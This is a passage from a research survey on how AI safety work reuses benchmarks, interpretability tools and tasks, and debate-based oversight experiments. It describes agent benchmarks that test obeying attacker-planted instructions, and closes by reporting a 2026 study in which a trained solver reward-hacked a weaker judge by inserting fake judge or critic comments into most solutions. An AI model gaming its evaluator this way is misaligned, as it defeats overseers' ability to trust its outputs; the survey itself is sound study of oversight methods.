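This is one of the few measured trends towards reuse in safety evaluation, although it concerns how researchers build datasets and covers only two years. It also means that counting benchmark names can understate how much papers share. For example, if one team tests its model on an established set of harmful requests and another uses a new benchmark that draws half its requests from that set, comparing the benchmarks by name would show no overlap.

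Copying can also spread old mistakes. If several later benchmarks copy an ambiguous question from 2022, their results may agree partly because they share that question. Many datasets also change the questions they borrow, for example by rewriting them with a language model, so the copies often no longer match the originals. To measure this kind of reuse, researchers would need to compare the prompts and record which older dataset each came from.

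### Similar designs with different results

Safety benchmarks also resemble one another in how they work. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. It classified 170 (81 percent) as testing only known risks with predetermined methods, such as standard jailbreak prompts. It also found that 166 (79 percent) relied mainly or only on a rate of binary outcomes, such as attack success rate, and that only 36 distinguished harms by severity.

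The survey does not include the number of papers that use each benchmark. It suggests that benchmark developers share a format, in which they write a fixed list of prompts, mark each response as safe or unsafe, and report a percentage. Researchers can agree on this format and still disagree about which prompts to include and what counts as unsafe.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, classified 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 by six design choices. The last column below shows the effective number, introduced in the previous section, calculated from their counts. A value of 1 would mean that the developers of every benchmark made the same choice.

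| Design choice | Most common option | Benchmarks (of 40) | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test environment | An isolated sandbox | 34 | 1.4 |
| Scoring | Fixed rules | 28 | 1.9 |
| Tools available to the agent | A limited set | 26 | 2.1 |
| Usefulness of the agent | Not measured | 24 | 2.2 |
| Behaviour scored | Particular actions | 16 | 3.3 |
| Source of the danger | Material the agent encounters | 13 | 4.4 |

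Developers agree most about where to run a test and least about what kind of danger to test for. The most common options also take fairly little effort, since a sandbox with a few tools is easier to build than a realistic workplace, and fixed rules are easier to apply than human judgement. Some of the similarity may therefore come from convenience rather than agreement that these are the best ways to test safety.

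The categories are broad, so benchmarks in the same category can still use different protocols. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test whether an agent obeys instructions planted by an attacker and score particular actions with fixed rules. But AgentDojo checks the state of the simulated environment, while InjecAgent checks whether the agent called the attacker's tool. An agent that called the tool without achieving the attacker's goal could fail InjecAgent's kind of check and pass AgentDojo's.

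Li, Fung and colleagues tested whether such differences matter by running twelve models on four agent benchmarks and comparing the safety rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random rankings. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so they found no evidence that the benchmarks agreed on which models were safer.

Benchmarks may give different results because they use different methods or because they test for different dangers. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out a user's harmful request. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it resists planted instructions, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to meet a target. A model that is good at refusing harmful requests could still follow instructions hidden in an email. To isolate the effect of method, researchers would need to compare several benchmarks for the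 same danger, preferably on more than twelve models.

The four benchmarks do not all rank models in the same order, so it matters which one a paper uses. A paper that reports only AgentHarm results cannot substitute for one that reports only InjecAgent results, even though both are about the safety of agents.

### Do papers share evaluation harnesses?

An evaluation harness could make results more comparable even if researchers kept using many benchmarks, because it would run them all consistently. Three of the best-known harnesses are the Language Model Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit EleutherAI; HELM, from Stanford; and Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute.

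Most of the evidence on harnesses is about which datasets they contain. Röttger and colleagues compared nine evaluation suites and leaderboards, including EleutherAI's harness and three versions of HELM. The nine together contained 26 open safety datasets, 17 of which appeared in only one suite. TruthfulQA appeared in four suites, and five other datasets appeared in three each. Overlap between independent teams may be even lower, because this comparison counts the three versions of HELM as separate suites.

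A dataset's presence in a harness does not show that anyone has run it. A researcher can install EleutherAI's harness for a mathematics test and never run its safety tasks. Röttger and colleagues recommended adapting such a framework so that developers could run the same safety tests with reproducible results, so at the end of 2024 they evidently did not think any harness already served this purpose.

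Adoption by institutions differs from use in papers. If a government institute makes Inspect its standard software, its staff may run hundreds of evaluations with it and publish only a few. A list of institutes that use Inspect would then understate how many evaluations depend on it, and would be almost no help in estimating the share of research papers that do. Conversely, a harness popular among graduate students might appear in many papers without any institute having adopted it.

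Researchers could count use in papers by searching published code for import statements, but they would miss many papers that have no public code. In the sample that Chu and colleagues studied, 87 percent of papers that introduced benchmarks had a public repository, compared with 44 percent of the other papers, which matter most for measuring reuse. Researchers would therefore need to search the papers' text as well.

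The search should also record settings, because a harness lets users change the wording around each question, the number of worked examples, and the model or rule that scores the answers. Two papers that use the same benchmark and the same version of Inspect can still score answers differently, and may then report different numbers of harmful answers for the same model.

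## Has interpretability settled on common tools, models and tasks?

Interpretability researchers share several software libraries, a few small language models and at least one well-known test task, but they have not agreed on how to evaluate their results. The evidence comes from individual papers, surveys and reading lists. Nobody appears to have published a count of interpretability papers by library or model, so nobody knows what percentage use TransformerLens or GPT-2 small, or whether that percentage is rising.

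Researchers may document reuse by reporting in a paper that they ran a tool or model themselves, or they may only cite it, which shows just that they knew about it. Download figures would be less informative than documented use because they include coursework and automated software tests.

### Why this subfield is easier to measure

Interpretability researchers need a model's weights, and companies keep the weights of most leading models private. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) concludes that closed models are never sufficient for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. Open weights are sometimes sufficient, but researchers may also need the training data or code.

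Anyone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can also run the same version years later, whereas companies change and retire closed models. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of an earlier study that compared two versions of GPT-3.5. Neither version is still available, so nobody can repeat the study. In an interpretability paper, a model's name usually refers to particular files that anyone can download, which makes it much easier to link names to artefacts.

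A program that identified models by size would record GPT-2 small as two different models, because papers count its parameters differently. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025), which looks for the components behind biased outputs, lists 85 million parameters. Other papers usually give 124 million because they also count the embeddings, which convert words into numbers.

The software has distinctive names too, and researchers publish expensive artefacts, such as collections of trained networks, that others can cite and load by name, so it should be feasible to count use by library and model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) comes fairly close to the design this needs. For each paper it reviews, it records the model architecture, technique, model scale and whether open code is available. A study of reuse would also need to record the library and the exact model.

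### Software

Neel Nanda originally developed TransformerLens because standard machine learning software is designed for training models and makes it awkward to examine them afterwards. The library uses its own implementation of each model, as *nnterp* (2025) explains, whereas the newer nnsight wraps the original. A third library, SAELens, trains and loads sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These networks re-express a model's activations using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that people can understand each feature.

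Interpretability papers document the use of common tools, models and tasks. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (June 2025) reported an attempt to reproduce a 2024 study of how models select between a fact they have learned and a false statement in the prompt. Both teams used TransformerLens, but the original code was still hard to run because it was spread over several branches of a repository and many scripts needed significant changes.

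The evidence for nnsight and SAELens is more recent. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework, released in August 2026, for running whole interpretability experiments. The framework uses nnsight to access models and SAELens to load SAEs. *MURANO* also calls TransformerLens "widely used", which is probably right but isn't a measurement.

Interpretability researchers have several libraries to choose from. *Interpreto* (2025) cites TransformerLens, nnsight and two others for accessing activations, and SAELens and three others for training SAEs and similar networks. These citations don't show how many researchers use each library.

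Researchers' choice of library depends partly on the model they study. Most open models are available through Hugging Face's Transformers library, but each architecture has its own names for its components. TransformerLens standardizes these names, but its developers have to add support for every new architecture. The nnterp library instead adds standard names on top of nnsight. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that researchers who combine libraries may have to translate component names and convert outputs between formats. Interpretability software is therefore only partly standardized, even where the same few libraries are popular.

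This layering could also distort counts of library use. Murano runs on nnterp, which runs on nnsight. A script written with Murano might import only Murano, so a search of import statements would miss the other two. If researchers moved from nnsight to Murano, nnsight would appear to be losing users even though just as many people depended on it. Checking dependency records as well would help catch this indirect use.

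### Models

The closest thing to a count of the models used in interpretability research is a measure of how capable they are. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) took 184 papers from a 2024 survey of interpretability and looked up the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model each paper studied. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25 percent. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied only models that scored below 40 percent.

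This shows that researchers preferred weak models even when stronger ones were available, but not that they preferred the same ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimated missing scores from those of similar models. They were also arguing for their own software and computing service, which help researchers study larger models.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) counts results by model in a neighbouring field, research on what language models know about syntax. It reviews 337 papers published up to July 2025. BERT, which Google released in 2018, accounts for 30 percent of the results, and the four most-studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and multilingual BERT) account for 62 percent. These two figures imply a Herfindahl index of at least 0.12, which corresponds to at most about eight equally popular models.

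That is high concentration, but the percentages refer to results, and one paper can contribute many. In one part of the data, a single study supplied 77 percent of the accuracy scores for agreement and related phenomena. The review also covers linguistics rather than alignment, so its percentages do not apply to the interpretability papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker. Its most useful finding here is that most early papers studied models like BERT, which read a sentence in both directions, while later papers mostly studied models like GPT-2, which predict the next word.

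Some old models have remained in use in interpretability research. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared methods for interpreting and steering models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed the development of circuits, the small sets of components responsible for particular behaviours. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examined when findings about one model apply to another. The table shows the models used in these and other studies.

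| Documented use | GPT-2 small | Pythia | Gemma 2 2B | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues, 2024 | | 70M to 12B | | |
| Bhalla and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | | Yes | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B |
| *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, 2025 | Yes | 6.9B | | Llama 3.1 8B |
| *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, 2025 | Yes | | | Llama 2 |
| Trott, 2025 | | 14M to 410M | | |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | | Instruct version | Llama 2 13B |

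Researchers were still using GPT-2 small in 2026, seven years after its release. But these six papers were not randomly sampled, so they can't be used to tell whether its use has declined. Even if the share of interpretability papers using GPT-2 small had fallen from 60 percent to 5 percent, it would still be easy to find four that used it.

The Pythia models have lasted because EleutherAI trained them in a range of sizes and published 154 snapshots of each from different points in training. Tigges and colleagues considered training their own models, but chose Pythia because no other collection offered snapshots across so many sizes and training configurations. They excluded OLMo because some of its snapshots were missing. The smaller Pythia models also need little compute, and Trott did his experiments on a laptop.

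Reusing the same models makes results easier to compare but harder to generalize. Trott argues that interpretability lacks clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model should hold for others. He compares this to a similar problem in cognitive science, where researchers drew conclusions about all human minds after mostly studying English speakers from Western, industrialized countries.

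He tested one case on 36 Pythia models, from nine training runs at each of four sizes. At all four sizes, attention heads that focus on the previous word tended to emerge after about a thousand training steps, but their positions varied much more, especially between sizes. A researcher who studied only one model could therefore have generalized fairly reliably about when these heads appear, but not about where.

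### Published artefacts as a cause of reuse

Training a good set of SAEs takes a lot of computing power. Bhalla and colleagues give typical sizes of 16,000 to 65,000 features for small models and up to 16 million for large ones, and researchers may want a separate SAE for each layer. Many teams would rather use a set someone else trained. In 2024, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

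An SAE describes the activations of the model it was trained on, so anyone who wants to use Gemma Scope has a strong reason to study Gemma 2. Bayat Makou and colleagues used both in 2026, after Google had released newer Gemma models. Gemma Scope effectively determined their choice of model and technique. They loaded one of its SAEs with SAELens and gave it six sentences containing the word "California". Then they picked a feature that was active on that word and strengthened it while the model was writing.

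Like the free DNA probes in Fujimura's account, Gemma Scope is built on a hypothesis, in this case that a model's activations break down into separate, understandable features. A team that uses it because it is free may seem to have been persuaded of that hypothesis.

Private artefacts cannot spread in the same way. In 2024, Anthropic strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, whose weights outsiders do not have. This well-known demonstration inspired the California experiment, but Bayat Makou and colleagues say their version is not a reproduction, because it uses a different model, SAE, concept and way of changing the activations. A search for "feature steering" would count both as the same method.

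Common supply explains the shared use of specialized tools and models less well than it explains the shared use of Llama or Gemma 2, which researchers use throughout machine learning. TransformerLens, SAELens and Gemma Scope are mainly for studying the insides of models, and EleutherAI designed Pythia for research on how models learn.

A researcher could test whether publishing an artefact causes reuse by counting interpretability papers about Gemma 2 before and after Gemma Scope came out, and doing the same for open models of similar size and age that had no published SAEs. If Gemma 2 gained no more papers than the others, its popularity would need another explanation.

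### Test tasks

The best-known task in interpretability is indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers usually measure the difference between the scores (logits) that the model gives the two names. In 2022, Wang and colleagues used this task to identify a circuit in GPT-2 small, including "name mover" attention heads that copy the correct name to the end of the sentence.

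The greater-than task comes from a 2023 study by Hanna and colleagues, also on GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should choose a number above 32. The score is:

score = total probability of 33 to 99 − total probability of 00 to 32

Tigges and colleagues reran both tasks on Pythia. They generated 70 IOI sentences and 200 greater-than sentences with the original studies' programs, so they reused the tasks as well as their names. The circuits solved the tasks in broadly similar ways across training and model size, though the heads involved could change. One type of head made GPT-2 small worse at IOI but made the Pythia models better at it.

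This use is clearly documented, but only half of it is independent, because Michael Hanna, who led the original greater-than study, also co-wrote the Pythia study. The more recent evidence for greater-than is even weaker. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) cites the original study, but the citation does not show that anyone ran the task again.

IOI has stronger support from other teams. Bayat Makou and colleagues reproduced part of the original analysis on GPT-2 small to check that their software worked. When they replaced each head's output with its output from an altered sentence, the score fell most for the three name movers, as expected. But replacing all three heads' outputs with averages hardly changed the score (from 3.484 to 3.520), so this test did not show that the heads were necessary.

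In 2026, researchers could test new tools on IOI because the answer was already known. IOI already had this role in 2024, when Nanda, who by then led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*. One paper on his list trains SAEs on the IOI circuit and checks whether they find the features the circuit should contain. Another uses SAEs to learn more about the circuit.

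Nanda calls the IOI study a "classic" and says he learned a great deal from replicating it. He says that searching for circuits behind narrow tasks was very popular in 2023 but had since become somewhat less popular, and he saw little value in more manual studies of this kind on small models. IOI now resembles one of Kuhn's exemplars, a solved problem that is more useful for learning than for new research.

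### Common evaluations

Agreement is weakest on how to evaluate interpretability methods. Bhalla and colleagues wrote that the field had no established standard metrics, and Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, listed standardized benchmarks and metrics among the subjects for future work. Three benchmarks followed in 2025:

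- The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (2025), tests methods for finding circuits and for locating the variables a model uses in its computations.
- AxBench tests how well methods can steer a model towards a given concept.
- SAEBench tests SAEs, both on how accurately they reconstruct activations and on practical tasks such as removing gender bias.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, cites all three. But there appear to be no published figures on how many papers report a score on any of them, so it is too early to call them standards.

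In their survey, Barez and colleagues still describe the lack of standardized evaluation as a persistent problem. Researchers judge SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations, circuits by how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering techniques by how much they change the output. All three can be used to steer a model, but researchers can't use these scores to tell which steers best because each measures something different. Barez and colleagues propose their own framework with five dimensions, which they call a starting point. Each new proposal could eventually help researchers agree on a standard, but for now it adds another option.

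Separate evaluations can also be valuable. Bhalla and colleagues, working independently of the AxBench team, designed a test of steering with 10 topics and 210 open-ended prompts. They found that changing a model's activations often made its writing less coherent and worked less well than asking for the topic in the prompt. They say that AxBench led to similar results. Two separately built tests support that conclusion better than two papers using the same test would, since one flawed set of prompts could have skewed both papers' results.

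In the syntax literature, the most popular benchmark is still far from a standard. Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 papers and found that only 42 used any benchmark. Of those, 29 used BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, so more than 90 percent of the papers reviewed did not use it. The review analysed BLiMP scores from 25 papers, but 14 of them gave only an average, so their results on particular kinds of grammar could not be compared.

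### What surveys and reading lists show

Newcomers to interpretability learn some of the same examples, so the field has at least the beginnings of a canon. The clearest case is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. If "Dursley" has appeared earlier in a text, an induction head helps the model complete the name after "D". Nanda tells newcomers to study induction heads closely, Rai and colleagues use them to explain what a circuit is, and Barez and colleagues use them as a case study in three parts of their survey.

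This is good evidence that prominent researchers agree on what newcomers should know, but the selection is far from neutral. Nanda admits he favours recent papers and "shamelessly" recommends his own. Four of the eight main papers he lists on SAEs came from his team or from researchers he was mentoring. He also created TransformerLens, so his list and the popularity of that library are not independent signs of agreement.

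Surveys have a less obvious bias because they build on one another. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took their 184 papers from an earlier survey. Graichen and colleagues found some of theirs by keyword search and also searched the references of six earlier reviews and the papers that cited those reviews. A paper that the first surveys overlooked is more likely to be missing from later counts, and this makes the field look more unified than it is. A random sample of interpretability papers would avoid this problem.

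Researchers can share a canon of examples without agreeing on what the field is for. Barez and colleagues describe six research orientations. For example, some researchers want a complete account of how a model works, while others want only enough understanding to make it safer. Trott calls the field arguably "pre-paradigmatic", although by Kuhn's later account its researchers could already share several exemplars.

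### Lasting standards or temporary defaults?

A default is temporary if researchers drop it when a new model or technique arrives, and a lasting standard if it remains useful, though perhaps for another purpose.

Techniques seem to change fastest. Probes are simple classifiers trained to detect information in a model's activations. In the syntax literature, the number of papers that used them on models like BERT fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, and Graichen and colleagues suggest that an influential critique of probes may have caused the fall. In interpretability, SAEs replaced narrow circuits as the fashionable subject within about a year. Nanda expected the best practices for SAEs to be substantially different a year or two later, and by 2026 Barez and colleagues were comparing SAEs with several newer related methods, such as transcoders, which imitate part of a model's computation.

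Models and tasks have lasted longer because researchers tend to add new ones without discarding the old. The 2025 reproduction kept the original study's GPT-2 small and Pythia and added Llama 3.1 8B. Bhalla and colleagues tested GPT-2 small alongside three larger models. In 2026, the familiar result for GPT-2 small on IOI was still used to check new software. On this evidence, both the model and the task look like lasting reference points.

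TransformerLens has also stayed in use as models changed. In 2025, three years after the library's release, researchers were using it to run Llama 3.1. Its future depends on whether its developers can keep adding architectures, while nnsight avoids some of that work by using the models' original implementations. Gemma 2's position is less secure because much of its appeal comes from Gemma Scope, and researchers could switch quickly if an equally good set of SAEs became available for a better model.

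A yearly count of the models used in interpretability papers would need to separate papers that mainly study a model from those that use it only as a check or comparison. Suppose GPT-2 small appeared in 40 percent of papers in both 2023 and 2026, but most of those papers mainly studied it in 2023 and used it only for comparison in 2026. A simple count would show no change, even though researchers had moved their main work to other models.

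## Why do debate and other scalable oversight experiments differ in design?

Scalable oversight researchers have less in common than interpretability researchers, many of whom study the same models and test tasks even though they disagree about how to evaluate their results. The best-known scalable oversight protocol is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Debate experiments can differ in their questions, debaters, judges and scoring, which explains some of the conflicts between published results.

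### One debate from question to verdict

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, staged debates about scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know well. One question was about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true answer was that the government restricted an existing market, and the false answer was that it concentrated on exploratory research. With a human judge, the debate went like this:

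1. The judge picked the answer that seemed right and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers assigned one answer to each of two copies of the same model, Claude Opus 4.5.
3. Each copy wrote an argument of up to 100 words without seeing the other's.
4. Both copies read the transcript so far and wrote another argument, and then did so once more.
5. The judge read the whole debate, picked an answer again and gave a new confidence rating.

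The researchers then checked both of the judge's picks against the true answer. Debate rests on the idea that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, the copy defending the true answer should have an advantage, even when the judge knows little about aviation.

### What researchers change

To test debate, researchers need questions that are hard for the judge but whose answers the researchers know. They also have to give the debaters some advantage, which early experiments did mainly by hiding information from the judge. Parrish et al. (2022), Michael et al. (2023), Khan et al. (2024) and Arnesen et al. (2024) used QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions about long texts. The debaters could typically read the text, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted.

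Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, objected that superhuman AI systems would probably differ from people in reasoning and knowledge, not only in what they had read. They used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, and hid a text from the judge in only three. In the others, the debaters' advantage came from being stronger models than the judge. Researchers have since created gaps between debaters and judges in other ways. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, gave a calculator to some debaters but not to the judge. Rahman and colleagues (2025) chose judges with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change.

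Debate experiments also differ in whether the two sides speak at the same time or take turns. In the supersonic debate, both sides wrote at the same time. If they take turns, the second speaker can answer the first and gets the last word. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, compared the two arrangements on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion and found that taking turns significantly favoured the second speaker. These questions have no agreed answers, so the team could measure which side won but not whether the judge was right.

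Most researchers assign debaters their sides, which can force a model to defend an answer it would not have given. In "open" debate, which Kenton and colleagues introduced in 2024, one debater argues for the answer it would have chosen and the other opposes it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) goes further by having the proposer write its own solution and letting the critic decide whether to agree with it.

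Finally, some experiments prompt finished models to debate, while others use the judge's verdicts to train them. Irving and colleagues intended debate for training AI systems, but most experiments only use prompts, which takes less compute. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions.

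The two tables below compare nine experiments. The first covers results from before 2025, which are now mainly of historical interest because much stronger models have replaced the ones tested. "Consultancy" is a baseline in which a single model argues for one answer, and "direct answer" means the judge gets no help.

| | Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 |
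|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | QuALITY | QuALITY | Mainly QuALITY | Nine, including QuALITY | QuALITY |
| Judge's disadvantage | Limited access to the text | Hidden text | Hidden text | Hidden text (three tasks), weaker model | Hidden text |
| Debaters | People | People, GPT-4 | Models | Models | Models |
| Judge | People | People | People and models | Models | Model |
| Sides | Assigned | Assigned | Assigned | Assigned or chosen | Assigned |
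| Baseline | No debate | Consultancy | Consultancy, direct answer | Consultancy, direct answer | Consultancy |
| Trained to debate? | No | No | Mostly no | No | Yes |
| Metric | Judge accuracy | Judge accuracy | Judge accuracy | Judge accuracy | Judge accuracy |
| Result | No significant gain | Gain with human debaters only | Gain, larger with more persuasive debaters | Better than consultancy on all tasks, but clearly better than direct answers only with hidden text | Training raised judge accuracy |

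| | Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Carro and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Claims about COVID-19 and climate | Programming, visual logic puzzles | Competition-style mathematics | Facts about ten developments in science and technology |
| Judge's disadvantage | Prior beliefs, some of them false | Weaker model | Weaker model | Lack of expertise or weaker model, often with false beliefs |
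| Judge | People and models | Models | Model | People and models |
| Sides | Assigned | Chosen | Critic always opposes the solution | Assigned |
| Baseline | Consultancy | Consultancy with a chosen answer | Training without a critic | Judge's earlier answer, consultancy |
| Trained to debate? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Metric | Judge accuracy | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation, accuracy of solutions | Judge accuracy |
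| Result | Better than consultancy | Gain in three of five pairs of models | Less reward hacking, slightly better solutions | Gain for people, mixed for models |

All five of the earlier experiments used QuALITY, but none of the four later ones did. Judge accuracy was the common metric until 2026, when two of the three teams used other metrics. Consultancy has stayed in use more consistently, although its rules have changed. The tasks and metrics in these nine experiments have become less alike, but the experiments are a small, hand-picked part of a subfield with 164 papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker.

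### What hidden text and weak baselines explain

Much of the conflict comes from whether the experiments hid text from the judge. When Kenton and colleagues hid the text, judges were more accurate after a debate than when they answered directly, but judges who could read the text themselves did better still. When no text was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over answering directly. Khan and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in a few tests without hidden text, although they used the same model as debater and judge. Some of debate's early success therefore came from giving the judge useful quotations rather than from helping the judge spot bad arguments.

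Parrish and colleagues found no gain from debate on QuALITY, while later teams did. The debates run by Parrish and colleagues lasted only one or two turns, and their judges had different access to the text. The debaters' skill may also matter. Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues later got good results from models by selecting more persuasive arguments.

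Whether debate appears useful can depend on the baseline. In most experiments, the researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a judge answers 70 percent of questions correctly alone, but agrees with a consultant 80 percent of the time, whichever answer the consultant defends. The judge's accuracy with consultancy is then (80 + 20) / 2 = 50 percent. If debate produced an accuracy of 60 percent, it would be ten points better than consultancy but ten points worse than the judge working alone.

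Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that consultancy was probably a weak baseline for this reason. Elasky and colleagues avoided the problem by letting the consultant choose its answer, so their positive results are harder to dismiss.

Debate can also do badly when nothing is hidden from the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used expert-level questions on which two models disagreed. A weaker judge was right 49.2 percent of the time after a standard debate. Accuracy rose to 62.1 percent when the models could change their minds and worked together to find the source of their disagreement. However, Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Debate is meant to help even when one side tries to mislead the judge, so the two protocols address somewhat different problems.

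### When the critic is better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that predicts when debate will help. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out the rule behind a set of coloured grids. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, then decided whether the solution was correct.

Debate raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three of the five pairs of models, though one of those gains fell from 14 to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The other two pairs showed no significant change. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones in the three pairs that improved, and about as good as the judge in the other two.

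The judges also used the critic's arguments differently. In transcripts with correct verdicts, the successful judges nearly always checked the solution themselves. One of the unsuccessful judges, gpt-oss-20B, did so in 67 to 82 percent of consultancy transcripts but only 16 to 31 percent of debates. When a critic was present, gpt-oss-20B tended to summarize both sides' arguments instead of checking the solution.

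This is a plausible explanation, but five pairs are too few to establish it. The successful pairs also contained the most capable models, and every better critic was paired with a judge that checked. The experiment therefore cannot show whether one of these conditions would be enough on its own. A direct test would pair the same judge with critics of different quality.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Further rebuttals changed few verdicts, and Kenton and colleagues also found in 2024 that the number of turns made little difference. A single critique may be enough when the judge only has to assess one finished answer, but it may not be enough during training.

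### Why people and models responded differently

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to human and model judges, so their study can separate the effect of the judge from many of the other design choices. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten general topics and arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. The table gives their main results. The model judges in it had no beliefs added to their prompts, and all p-values are corrected for multiple tests.

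| Judge and protocol | Correct before | Correct after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People, debate on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
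| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

The study spread 507 people over five experiments. The percentages in the first row match 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people. That rise is significant, but the sample is too small to distinguish 57.6 percent from the 50 percent expected from guessing. The group also happened to start lower than the others, which may exaggerate the gain. Two other groups read debates and then discussed them with other people or with models. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points before the discussion, and neither rise was significant. The true benefit for people may therefore be closer to 10 points than to 16.

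The evidence that this benefit carries over to related subtopics is much weaker. Judges read a debate on one question and then answered another about the same general topic. They answered the second question correctly 58.4 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0). Because this figure is close to the 57.6 percent in the ordinary debates, Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transferred. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 percentage points, so the result neither confirms nor rules out a transfer.

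People seem to have gained more than most models partly because the models already knew the answers, and a judge that is right 92 percent of the time has little room to improve. When prompts gave the models general beliefs, half of them false, GPT-4o improved from 53.8 to 60.9 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3 to 60.1 percent. Both gains were significant, so the claim in the paper's title that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments is too strong.

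Prior knowledge cannot explain why GPT-5.2 improved while Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse, because they started at almost the same accuracy and judged the same debates. Chance may account for some of the difference, since Claude's fall was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are better than the judge, but not so much better that the judge cannot follow them. This would fit the large fall in accuracy for Gemma, a small model, but this study did not vary the gap in ability while holding everything else constant. A critic's advantage over the judge might also explain the difference, but Elasky and colleagues say that their test does not apply directly to debates with assigned sides.

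### Training changes what counts as success

Debate can help a judge and still be a bad way to train a model, because training gives the debaters many chances to find the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues studied this problem in 2026 with a model that answered a mathematics problem and a weaker judge that voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that the answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded for the share of votes that the answer was wrong.

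Without a critic, the solver learned to "reward hack", or win votes without giving right answers. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained fake comments from the judge or the critic. The reward kept rising as accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 percent, compared with a peak of 72.6 percent without a critic.

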